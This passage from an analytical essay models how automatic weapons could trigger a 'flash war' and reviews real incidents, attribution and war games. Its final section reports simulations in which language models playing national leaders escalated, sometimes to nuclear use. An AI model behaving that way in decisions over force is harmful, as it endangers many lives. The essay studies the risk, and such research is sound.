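The solution is q = 2/3. Two out of three accidental shots would lead to nothing serious, even though these batteries could have a runaway exchange. Three accidents in a row would end harmlessly about 30 percent of the time, so a few harmless accidents are weak evidence that two forces are safe near each other. If each of the five false alarms in the earlier example produced a shot, the chance of all five ending harmlessly would be only 13 percent.

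The model also assumes that the exchange starts with a single shot. If the same glint makes twenty drones fire by mistake at once, the exchange starts with twenty shots and averages 100 in total, even with g at 0.8. Designers who focus only on keeping g below 1 could miss this.

Ammunition limits how long the exchange can last. If the two swarms have 200 shots between them and g is 1.2, they run out after about 40 seconds. They may stop sooner, because destroyed drones cannot fire back. Losing both swarms would be serious, but it would not yet be a war, and no crew would have died.

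The fighting becomes a war only if it spreads to ships, airfields or cities. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how this could happen automatically. Governments that want to look tough program red lines into the drone fleets on their borders. When one side crosses a line, the other side's automatic response crosses one of the first side's more serious lines. This triggers a larger response, and the exchange escalates until almost everyone is dead. This thought experiment requires governments to have automated every level of their response. If they have automated only the lowest level, people must decide whether to go further.

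### Correcting for flight time

A two-second round is realistic only at close range. If two drones are 300 m apart and their weapons fly at 300 m/s, a shot takes one second to arrive. If the software then takes another second to detect the shot and fire back, the round lasts two seconds.

From 30 km away, the same weapon takes 100 seconds to arrive. If the other side fires back only after the weapon hits something, a person who needs a minute to act can do so before any return fire.

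A force that responds to the launch instead can reply much sooner. A sea-skimming missile 30 km away is still below a ship's radar horizon, but a rocket that climbs high soon comes into view. If a battery can work out the launch point and fire back in 10 seconds, its reply leaves while the first rocket is still in the air, and the other side's battery can respond to that reply in another 10 seconds.

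The table uses a g of 1.2 for each case. It assumes that the two sides have 200 shots in total and that a person needs one minute to intervene.

| Situation | Length of one round | Rounds of replies in the first minute | Time until both sides run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles at 30 km, reply after impact | 100 s | none | 33 minutes |
| Rockets at 30 km, reply after launch | 10 s | 6 | 3 minutes 20 s |
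| Drones 300 m apart | 2 s | 30, if ammunition lasted | 40 s |
| Jammers, lasers or cyber attacks | 0.5 s | 120, if ammunition lasted | 10 s |

In the rocket exchange, the two batteries have fired about 13 rockets by the time a person can intervene. Those rockets could kill people, and some may be impossible to recall, but the person can still prevent most of the exchange. The drones have used up their ammunition before the minute is over.

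The last row is the least certain. A laser beam crosses 30 km in a ten-thousandth of a second, but it may have to stay on its target for several seconds to do damage. Jammers and cyber weapons do not run out of ammunition in the usual sense, so an exchange between them might not stop by itself.

Distance therefore matters more than the speed of the software. Halving the drones' reaction time from 1 second to 0.5 shortens a round from 2 seconds to 1.5. With the original reaction time, moving the swarms from 300 m to 3 km apart lengthens a round from 2 seconds to 11. But forces are most tempted to automate when rounds are shortest, because they gain most from removing the operator then, even though an exchange would also be hardest to stop.

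### Interception and return fire

Shooting down an incoming missile does not usually add to g, because it gives the other side nothing new to answer. It can also reduce g. If both sides reply only to missiles that get through, and their defences stop half of them, g falls from 1.2 to 0.6. An accidental shot then starts an exchange averaging 2.5 shots, including the first.

Return fire adds to g. If a computer aims artillery at the mortar that launched a shell and fires without human approval, the other side's computers have a new shot to respond to. The Phalanx in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles, not at their launchers, so it is a poor example of a weapon that could cause a flash war, although it is one of the best-known automatic weapons.

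Automatic defences can still provoke a shot when they mistake an aircraft for a threat. On 24 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Iraq locked its radar onto an American F-16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot responded with a missile that homes in on radar. US Central Command said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* that the missile damaged the battery's radar but injured no one.

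StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. That website is a weak source, and the other accounts do not mention this. If it is right, an encounter between a machine and a person nearly killed people in the same army. The Patriot had not fired, so counting only shots would miss its part in the incident.

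Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot had done the right thing and might have thought the radar was Iraqi. A drone programmed to attack any radar that locked onto it would have done the same. Leys describes a similar scenario between enemies, in which an American unmanned aircraft classifies a Chinese air defence radar as hostile and fires first. The fight destroys both machines and their records, so neither government can find out why it started, and each accuses the other.

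A defensive weapon could set off the other side's forces if anything it does automatically, including switching on a radar, could look like an attack. Most missile interceptions would not look like one, but locking onto a crewed aircraft often would.

### MonsterMind

In cyber operations, the equivalent of interception is blocking an intruder, and the equivalent of return fire is attacking the computer that the intrusion seems to come from. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told Wired magazine that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports him as saying that the software would watch internet traffic for patterns that suggested a foreign attack and could fire back without human involvement.

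Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". In the model, such a mistake adds a third country to an exchange that began between two. A battery can trace a rocket's path back to where it was launched, but a program that traces an intrusion may find only the last computer in a long chain.

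The evidence for MonsterMind is thin. The public account rests on Snowden's word, he described the program as still "in the works", and the agency declined to discuss the specifics. An insider found automatic return fire plausible enough to warn about in 2014, but there is no proof here that the United States ever used such a program, or that a rival had one that would have responded.

An automatic cyber exchange may also be harder to sustain than the half-second rounds in the table suggest. Messages cross the world in a fraction of a second, but a counter-attack usually needs a weakness in the particular computer it targets. If the program has no suitable attack ready, g could be close to zero however fast the network is.

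### The search for a real case

No publicly known incident includes all four steps, with automatic weapons on both sides firing back and forth until the exchange became too fast for the people in charge to control. The encounter between the F-16 and the Patriot comes closest, but a person fired the only shot, which ended the encounter. Janes reported that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, and there is no public sign that the Americans fired back.

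Two automatic forces have had few opportunities to set each other off. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that forces have not widely used their automatic defensive modes in conflicts. Opposing systems would also have to be within range of each other and have permission to shoot back. The lack of cases is reassuring about the defences in service today, but we can infer little from it about swarms that nobody has yet deployed against each other.

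The war in Ukraine has put far more unmanned weapons close together than any earlier conflict. By late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could pursue and strike a target by themselves once they had locked onto it, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), and manufacturers on both sides were experimenting with drones that recognise targets on their own. But these drones do not watch for an attack and fire back. Each one is destroyed when it strikes and a person has to launch the next, so every exchange of strikes still involves a human, however many drones are in use.

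No public simulation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run two weapons' firing software against each other and measured g, though armed forces may have done so in secret. Recent published simulations have instead tested language models as decision-makers, examining the advice or orders a model might give. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in simulated settings that included nuclear strikes.

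*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, makes a reasonable case that common fears about autonomous weapons do not match the technology or leave out the wider process by which armed forces control the use of force. Commanders would choose a real swarm's position, its firing rules and the number of drones to launch, and any of these choices could keep an exchange small. However, CNA measures risk mainly by civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces. A swarm could have an excellent record on both and still react badly to an enemy swarm it had never encountered.

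People can also escalate quickly without automatic weapons. A fictional history from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2018) describes a "flash war" between the United States and China that kills millions in less than two hours. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and leaders on both sides authorise the nuclear strikes themselves, believing they are acting in self-defence.

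## Reading and answering a shot that nobody intended

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The BrahMos, which can carry a nuclear warhead, came down about 125 km inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). At roughly 900 m/s, a BrahMos covers that distance in a little over two minutes. Pakistan had no time to ask India what was happening, but it did not have to respond that quickly. If it had relied on a battery that automatically fired back at the launch site, it could have retaliated before anyone in Islamabad knew about the missile.

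A mistaken shot leads to war only if people decide to answer it with force, or have already programmed their machines to do so. Whoever decides will want to know who died, whether the shot fits a pattern, how soon the weapon's owner admitted a mistake and what else was happening. If the weapon was autonomous, they also have to judge whether a malfunction is a believable explanation.

The table compares eight incidents since 2018, some of which began with deliberate acts. The last column is partly a judgement because governments seldom explain fully why they held back.

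| Event | What went wrong | Response | Why it stopped or grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone clash over Syria, February 2018 | Israel said an Iranian drone had entered its airspace, which Iran denied | Israel bombed the drone's base, Syria shot down an Israeli F-16, and Israel hit 12 targets | It grew after Israel lost the jet and stopped after Russia stepped in |
| US Global Hawk drone, June 2019 | Iran shot it down, and the two sides disagreed about whose airspace it was in | Trump called off air strikes, and the US used cyber attacks | The drone had no crew, and the strikes might have killed 150 people |
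| BrahMos missile, March 2022 | Indian officers departed from procedure | Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry, and India held its own | The missile hurt nobody, and India admitted the accident |
| Missile near a British aircraft, September 2022 | A Russian pilot reportedly misunderstood an order | Britain paused its flights, then resumed them with escorts | The missile missed, and Britain accepted Russia's explanation |
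| US Reaper drone, March 2023 | A Russian jet harassing the drone hit its propeller | The US protested and kept flying | The drone had no crew, and the defence ministers talked |
| Drones over Poland, September 2025 | Russian drones crossed the border, by mistake or on purpose | Poland and its allies shot some down and held talks in NATO | Poland did not retaliate against Russia |
| Drones in Azerbaijan, March 2026 | Drones hit an airport and fell near a school | Azerbaijan blamed Iran and told its army to prepare a response | Iran denied involvement, and the presidents spoke within days |
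| Drone in Lithuania, October 2026 | Russian jamming may have diverted a Ukrainian drone | Lithuania sounded air-raid alerts | The drone hurt nobody, and Ukraine apologised the same day |

Nobody has reported that any of the weapons in these cases chose its own target, and presidents, ministers and commanders decided how to respond. The incidents are evidence of how states respond to a confusing act. They can't be used to estimate how often an autonomous weapon would fire by mistake, or to predict what it would fire at.

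### Who was killed

None of the first shots in the table killed anyone, which probably explains much of the restraint. Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that India and Pakistan handled the BrahMos incident calmly because there were no casualties. In 2019 President Trump said he had stopped strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him they would kill 150 people, because this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". DW reported that he also told NBC he had not given final approval, so it is unclear how close the strikes came.

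The clash over Syria shows what can happen when a crewed aircraft is lost. About an hour after shooting down the drone, Israel sent eight jets against Iranian targets in Syria. One of them, an F-16, was shot down, the first Israeli jet lost to enemy fire since 1982. Both crew members survived, one with severe injuries. Israel responded with strikes on 12 targets, including three air defence batteries and four Iranian positions, according to The Iran Primer. The strikes reportedly destroyed half of Syria's active air defences, according to CSIS's *Israel Strikes Iranian, Syrian Assets* (2018). Business Insider's *Israel was about to get 'a lot more violent' with Syria* reports that Israel had planned further strikes until President Putin telephoned Prime Minister Netanyahu.

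The injured airman was probably only one of the reasons for the larger raid. Syria had just shown that its missiles could bring down Israeli jets, so Israel also had a military reason to destroy the batteries.

Deaths do not always lead to retaliation. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine, missile explosions killed two civilians in a Polish village about four miles from the border (Cleverly, 2022, *Missile strike in Poland*, statement to the British parliament). Polish and NATO leaders soon said that the missile was probably Ukrainian, fired in defence against the Russian attack. Poland had no wish to punish Ukraine, but it would have found the deaths much harder to overlook if the missile had been Russian.

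### One shot or a pattern

On 10 September 2025, drones crossed into Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. The Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said drones had breached Polish airspace 19 times and had not veered off course, according to The Kyiv Independent. Trump said it "could have been a mistake". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Moscow called the accusations groundless and said it had not planned to attack any targets in Poland.

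The number of drones is strong evidence against a mistake only if each drone strayed independently. If Russia had launched 400 drones, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of straying into Poland, about four would have done so, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in ten million. But a single cause, such as jamming or a faulty map, could have diverted many drones together, and then this calculation would not apply. Better evidence of intent is a report that at least one drone was heading for the airport at Rzeszów, a hub for military aid to Ukraine. Radio Moldova's *Polish officials deny Russian drones entered by mistake* relays this report from the German news agency dpa, but the sources were unnamed.

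Autonomous weapons would make it harder to tell from a pattern of shots whether they were intended. If two human crews fire across a border on the same day, an accident is hard to believe, because separate crews seldom make the same mistake at once, but two launchers running the same software might well do so.

Suppose a government is 91 percent sure that a first shot was accidental. It thinks a deliberate attacker would have a 25 percent chance of firing again that day, while a second accident would have a 1 percent chance. After a second shot, its confidence that the shots were accidental falls to about 29 percent. But if the launchers share a fault that makes a second accident just as likely as a second attack, the government should still be 91 percent sure after the second shot. Only the launchers' owner is likely to know about the fault.

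### "Technical malfunction"

Twice in 2022, governments blamed a "technical malfunction" for something that people had apparently done. India first said that a malfunction had occurred during routine maintenance of the BrahMos missile, according to TRT World. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry, but India refused and held its own, The Express Tribune's *India fires three officers over missile fiasco* reported. In August the Indian air force announced that three officers had not followed procedure and that the government had dismissed them.

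The second case came closer to killing people. On 29 September 2022 two Russian Su-27 fighters approached an unarmed British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea, and one of them released a missile. Britain suspended its patrols, and the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, wrote to his Russian counterpart. Russia replied on 10 October, blaming a technical malfunction. Ten days later Wallace told parliament that British analysis supported this explanation and that he did not consider the incident a deliberate escalation. According to Hansard's *Ukraine Update* (2022), he had restarted the patrols with fighter escorts and told Russia about the escorts in advance so that there would be "no surprises".

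A year later the BBC gave a different account, carried in RNZ's *Russian pilot fired at British spy plane, incident covered up as 'malfunction'* (2023). Three Western defence sources said that a Russian ground controller had used words to the effect of "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission to fire, and his missile failed to lock on. The other pilot swore at him, but the first pilot released a second missile, which fell from the wing. The British aircraft, which could carry a crew of up to 30, intercepted the Russian communications.

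If the sources are right, Britain probably had evidence against the explanation it accepted. Britain may have wanted to protect its intelligence methods, and neither side wanted a fight. Blaming a malfunction let both governments treat the incident as closed. This suggests that an excuse does not have to be true, or even fully believed, to stop a clash, provided the injured side wants it to stop. But each false claim of a malfunction makes later, true claims harder to believe.

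A quick admission probably helps keep an accident from escalating. On 18 October 2026 a drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car. Ukraine apologised the same day, said that Russian electronic warfare might have redirected the drone, and offered to share information, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). However, the two countries are on friendly terms, which may have mattered more than the speed of the apology.

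After the Reaper collision in March 2023, the US military said that two Russian Su-27s had dumped fuel on the drone and flown in front of it before one hit its propeller. Russia denied any contact, although the Pentagon had video of the encounter. Michigan Public's *Despite downed drone, U.S. says it will keep flying near Ukraine* (2023) reported that the United States summoned the Russian ambassador and that the two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. The crisis went no further even though Russia admitted nothing, so an admission is useful but not essential, at least when nobody has died.

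### Whether anyone would believe that a machine malfunctioned

Modern Diplomacy's *Publicizing the Bugs, Malfunctions, Failures, and Locations of Lethal AWS* (2024) identifies attribution as the main reason a faulty autonomous weapon could cause escalation. Attribution here means working out who did something, whether they intended it, and why. Governments sometimes cannot tell who was responsible. Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026) reports that when a drone crossed into Latvia on 27 November 2026, the Latvian military sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying where the intruder had come from.

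If the owner is known, a government can compare how often accidental and deliberate shots happen. Let a be the chance of an accidental shot in a given week and d the chance of a deliberate one, both of them small. When a shot comes, the chance that it was an accident is about:

a ÷ (a + d)

The figures below are invented to show how autonomy and a crisis affect the result.

| Situation | a | d | Chance that the shot was an accident |
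|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon fired by a person, quiet times | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Error-prone autonomous weapon, quiet times | 10 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| The same weapon, if its owner might exploit the excuse | 10 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 67% |
| The same weapon in a severe crisis | 10 in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | 17% |

Autonomy makes a claim of malfunction more believable because everyone knows that software fails, but less believable because it gives an attacker a convenient excuse. In this example, the crisis matters more than either effect. Accidents become more common in a crisis because commanders switch on more weapons and put more of them in automatic mode. But deliberate shots become 50 times as common, and accidents would have to increase by the same factor for the claim to remain as believable as it was in the second row.

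Modern Diplomacy proposes that owners publicise their weapons' faults and locations. Doing so before any incident would raise a rival's estimate of *a* when the owner has less reason to lie. Owners would be reluctant, because an enemy could use the same list to find the weapons and exploit their faults. A rival could also see the list as an alibi prepared in advance.

An owner can support the claim afterwards by doing something that harms its own interests. India dismissed three officers, whereas Russia gave a medal to the pilot who brought down the Reaper, the BBC reported. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no crew to discipline. The owner could instead ground every copy of the weapon until engineers found the fault, which a government planning another attack would not want to do. In a crisis, though, an owner that was telling the truth might also be afraid to ground them.

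Even a proven malfunction may not settle whether an act was intentional, because a state can intend part of an act and not the rest. General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, said after the Reaper collision that the interception and the aggressive behaviour were intentional, but that he did not know whether the contact was. A government could say something similar about an autonomous weapon whose owner had placed it near a border in automatic mode, since the owner chose to take the risk even without choosing that particular shot. The Forge notes that Iranian leaders went further over Iran Air flight 655 and treated a mistaken shot as deliberate.

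### Whether unmanned machines invite bolder acts

The Forge uses these incidents to argue that unmanned weapons create a moral hazard, in which people take greater risks because they do not bear the consequences. It applies the idea both to sending a drone somewhere too dangerous for a pilot, as Iran may have done in 2018, and to attacking a rival's drone in the expectation of a mild response, as Iran may have done in 2019 and Russia in 2023. Attacking a drone is closer to a bet on the rival's restraint than to moral hazard in the strict sense.

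Some evidence supports that bet. According to WOAI (2019), Iran said it had refrained from shooting down an American P-8 patrol plane that was near the Global Hawk and had 35 people aboard. If it did, Iranian commanders saw a difference between the two targets. But the claim also suited Iran, because it let Iran present itself as restrained.

The Reaper case is weaker evidence, because Russian pilots were apparently reckless around other planes whether or not anyone was aboard. General James Hecker said in U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) that the collision nearly caused both aircraft to crash. The Russian pilot was therefore risking his own life. Six months earlier, another Russian pilot had fired at a crewed aircraft over the same sea. Wallace also mentioned a Russian fighter that had come within 15 feet of a NATO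 aircraft.

The reply to the moral-hazard argument is that losing a machine makes a government less angry than losing people. Trump's decision in 2019 fits this, as do Lin-Greenberg's war games, in which officers retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a crewed aircraft. The American cyber attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries were an escalation into a new domain, as The Forge says, but they replaced air strikes that a general expected to kill 150 people.

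Both arguments can be right, because one is about how many incidents happen and the other is about how each one ends. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two incidents a year, each with a 10 percent chance of growing into a larger fight. That averages one larger fight every five years. If drones raise the number of incidents to ten a year but cut the chance to 3 percent, there is a larger fight about every three years. If they cut it to 1 percent, there is one every ten years. Nobody has reliable figures for how often incidents happen or how likely they are to grow. A full comparison would also have to measure how bad the fights are, since one that begins with a lost drone may stay smaller.

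A mild response depends on the target having no one aboard, so it can't be expected when an autonomous weapon mistakenly fires on a crewed ship, even though the weapon itself is unmanned.

### Why quiet endings are weak evidence

None of the eight incidents led to a new war, but eight are too few to show that the risk is low, even if they were a random sample. If each incident had a 31 percent chance of starting a war, all eight would still end without one about 5 percent of the time.

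These incidents are not a random sample either. The list leaves out those that governments kept secret, and the British case might still look like a harmless fault if nobody had talked to reporters. If an incident does lead to war, people may remember it as the opening attack rather than as a mistake. Most importantly, neither government expected the other to launch a major attack that week in most of these cases, so d in the formula was low. The leaders also had from an hour to several weeks to choose their response.

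The strikes on Azerbaijan came closer to a severe test. On 5 March 2026, less than a week into the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit the airport in Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan that borders Iran, and fell near a school. bne IntelliNews' *Iran hits Azerbaijan's Nakhchivan with Shahed drones* pointed out that Nakhchivan's position exposed it to stray weapons. President Ilham Aliyev nevertheless called the strike an act of terror and demanded an apology. Airwars reported that he told the military to "prepare and implement response measures". Iran's president telephoned him within days to deny any involvement, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran denies role in drone attack on Azerbaijan’s Nakhchivan*, and both governments turned to diplomacy.

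In this case the dispute eased even though the first public interpretation was hostile. But Azerbaijan was a bystander, and Iran was already fighting several countries and had good reason not to add another enemy. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how Washington or Tehran would have interpreted a stray missile on the eve of the war.

The Forge says that in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, Azerbaijani drone crews with narrow camera views and too much data to process made errors that led to strikes in civilian areas. It says both sides then fired on population centres until peacekeepers arrived. Mistakes are hard to tell from deliberate attacks in a war like that, including for the people under fire. If the BrahMos had landed during an air battle between India and Pakistan, Pakistani commanders would have had about two minutes' warning and good reason to expect more missiles.

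## Testing the danger in war games and experiments

Researchers use imaginary crises to study how weapons that react automatically might affect real ones. In a war game, people play commanders or governments in an invented conflict, and rules or a referee determine the results of their decisions. Some games are exploratory and run only once or twice. Others are closer to laboratory experiments, in which many teams face the same crisis except for one detail that the designers vary at random among them.

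### What a game can establish

Exploratory games are useful for finding events that nobody had planned for. Yuna Wong, who has designed war games at the RAND Corporation, cites Schelling's remark in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Players also explain their choices as they make them. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks argues that how and why players decide is part of a game's value, especially if it runs only once or twice. The disarmament school ISODARCO (2024) teaches that games also make each side respond to what the other does, which a survey cannot reproduce.

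Games are much worse at showing how likely something is. Suppose half the teams in a game retaliate after a mistaken shot. If a severe crisis comes once in 50 years and a weapon misfires in 1 of every 100 such crises, the chance of a misfire followed by retaliation is 1 in 10,000 per year. If it misfires in one of every five, the chance is 1 in 500. The game provides only the retaliation rate, which may not match what people would do in a real crisis because the players know that nobody will die.

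A single run of a war game is even weaker evidence. It can end in war when only 5 percent of runs would, so one alarming result is compatible with a fairly safe situation.

Repeating a war game with random changes can help show whether a weapon causes escalation. If teams with an automatic weapon escalate far more often than teams in the same crisis without one, the weapon is probably the cause, even though neither rate would hold in a real crisis.

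### Machine speed and signals

RAND's war game comes closest to testing the fear of a flash war. Wong and colleagues wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast. They set the game in a future where China is the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems.

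RAND's report on the game, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the war game. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

The players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve. This makes sense as a bargaining tactic because a commander who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down at the last moment. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, compares it to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. He describes a thought experiment by Horowitz in which President Kennedy, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, has a system programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to run the American blockade. If Soviet leaders had believed the threat, they might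 have turned their ships around sooner. But Kennedy could not have let a ship through if its captain had misunderstood his orders.

The setting that shows resolve also leaves no time for anyone to correct a mistake, and a commander is most likely to want to show resolve when a crisis is already dangerous.

The other side's machines may also miss the signal. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading human signals, especially attempts to calm things down. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who contributed to the report, gives the example of one side reducing its attacks to make room for talks. The other side's weapons, instructed to exploit every tactical opportunity, treat the lull as a chance to attack harder. This is Laird's argument; the game did not measure it. A programmer could prevent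 such a response only by anticipating what a lull might mean.

RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends games with more scenarios. The game shows that players can reach machine-speed escalation through moves that seem reasonable to them at the time. It cannot show that speed was the cause, because every side had autonomous systems and there was no slower version for comparison. People around a table also can't play at machine speed, so the rules or a referee have to fill in what the weapons did between human decisions. The designers' beliefs about software therefore affect the result.

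### The first deaths

The fighting in the game grew until it killed people, and Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Her team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

Lin-Greenberg tested this point more carefully and found that officers retaliate less for a lost drone than for a crewed aircraft. He compared the two losses in similar circumstances, using war games, surveys and discussions, according to The Forge. Because the comparison changes little except whether anyone was aboard, it is better evidence than RAND's game that deaths make the difference. But people chose every response at their own pace. The result is therefore evidence of how a government might treat a lost drone, but not of how many more drones the two sides' software would destroy before the government heard about it.

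Together, the two studies suggest that a fight between machines might not escalate until it kills somebody. How soon that happens depends on how many people are nearby and how many shots the machines fire. Suppose 1 shot in 50 hits a vehicle or ship with people aboard. In the earlier example, two rocket batteries fired about 13 rockets before a person could intervene. The chance that at least one of those rockets hit a crewed target would be 23 percent. If the exchange ran to its full 200 shots, the chance would be 98 percent.

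A mild response to a lost drone also has a drawback. RAND found that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, and one plausible reason is that a rival has less to fear from destroying a machine. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* also raises the concern that uncrewed systems invite bolder acts, and notes that rivals have not yet settled what counts as crossing a line. For example, when China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, it called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful.

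### Switching on the weapon, and the misfire

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has run a larger game about a weapon that fires by mistake. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The game apparently ran from August 2023 to November 2024, the dates given in the archive record *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas).

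In the war game set out in the Hoover Institution's briefing for players, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), the players are deputies to senior American officials. Small boats of the Chinese maritime militia are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The militia has fired on a helicopter and missed, and the ships' crews are struggling to keep up. A new AI system connects the defences of all the ships in the group. According to the briefing, it is 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat when it operates fully autonomously. Teams advise the president on seven possible orders, which range from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI choose targets and shoot.

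The designers randomly varied what they told teams about the system's accuracy and its crew's training. Some teams learned that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others 95 to 99 percent. Some heard that the crew was well trained, and others that only part of the crew had hands-on experience. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the human teams' choices.

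The result for accuracy is surprising, because in 300 encounters with harmless boats the less accurate system would misjudge 45 to 90 and the better one 3 to 15. Teams may have distrusted both systems, or they may not have worked out what the percentages meant. The game was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. With about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, and about half of them choosing a given order, the difference would have to be nearly 30 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance.

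The second part of the game is set three days later, when a destroyer linked to the system fires on militia boats, causing many casualties. This happens to every team, because the president switches the system on even if the team advised against it. The designers wrote the misfire into the story, so it is not evidence that automatic mode is dangerous.

The second part tests how China's response to the shooting affects the teams' choices. Some teams learn that China is asserting control over the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Others learn that it has condemned the shooting but called for calm, and that its boats have withdrawn from around the carrier group. This difference affected what the teams chose, which fits the real incidents, where a government's reaction depended heavily on what else the other side was doing.

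Lamparth and colleagues also found that teams whose first move was aggressive were aggressive again in 94 percent of cases, while teams whose first move was de-escalatory went on to be aggressive in 65 percent. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers classed "preserve the status quo" as aggressive, and even an order that left both targeting and firing to people. A team could therefore count as aggressive without wanting to shoot at anyone.

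In autumn 2025 Keating played a version of the game from the Chinese side. The system had been 95 percent accurate in tests. His group of policy staff and China specialists kept it in a mode that required a human order before firing. A few days later in the game, it malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed people aboard. The United States began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the players received reports that an official alliance was close.

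All the groups in that session kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In the story, the approval requirement failed to stop the shot, so the players' caution did not help them. The game doesn't show how often a real safeguard would fail in this way, but it does show that persuading people to keep control is a separate problem from building a weapon that stays under it. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official now at GovAI, told Keating that human control means, at a minimum, that a system never exceeds the authority people have given it.

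Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war games, told Keating that the scenario has lately "felt a little bit less like science fiction". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a real scare involving AI between the two countries.

The players' reluctance to trust the machine is not unique to Hoover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024) describes a tabletop exercise on nuclear decisions in which players had more confidence in advice from humans than from machines, the opposite of automation bias. But these players were using an unfamiliar system and had time to argue about it. A sailor who has watched the same gun work correctly for six months may trust it far more, and a game that lasts an afternoon cannot reproduce that experience.

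### Whether a rival's AI makes players strike first

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of games from early 2023, played by people with at least ten years of experience in national security. The designers randomly varied what the players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security institutions. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy, though players who fear losing to a faster opponent should be readier to strike early if they believe that their rival has advanced AI.

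This is some evidence against the idea that leaders will panic merely because a rival has more AI. It is weaker evidence against Schelling's model, where the temptation to attack first comes from a particular military danger. AI in a rival's institutions could mean better intelligence reports or quicker logistics, which pose no immediate threat. A player who hears that the rival's missiles can destroy an airfield in the next ten minutes, and that no person needs to approve the launch, has a much stronger reason to attack first.

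### Language models in the place of leaders

Many recent experiments replace the players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in invented international crises. Almost all tended to escalate, sometimes as far as launching nuclear weapons, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Those models are several generations old, but newer ones have also escalated. In Payne's nuclear crisis study, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

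Other results are less alarming. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute, and at first the players avoided war. League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives influence escalation more than any disposition in the model. If so, a model told to win territory may escalate where the same model told to protect its population would not. They acknowledge that a few runs cannot settle this and call for controlled games with many repetitions. Keating also reports that some researchers have gotten less escalatory options from models by giving them better instructions.

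In the Hoover study, people and models played the same game. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 simulated games for each way of setting up a model. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. But telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the outcome. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, and the length of their discussion affected how aggressive they were. These are serious faults in a substitute for human players, although they may not apply to today's models.

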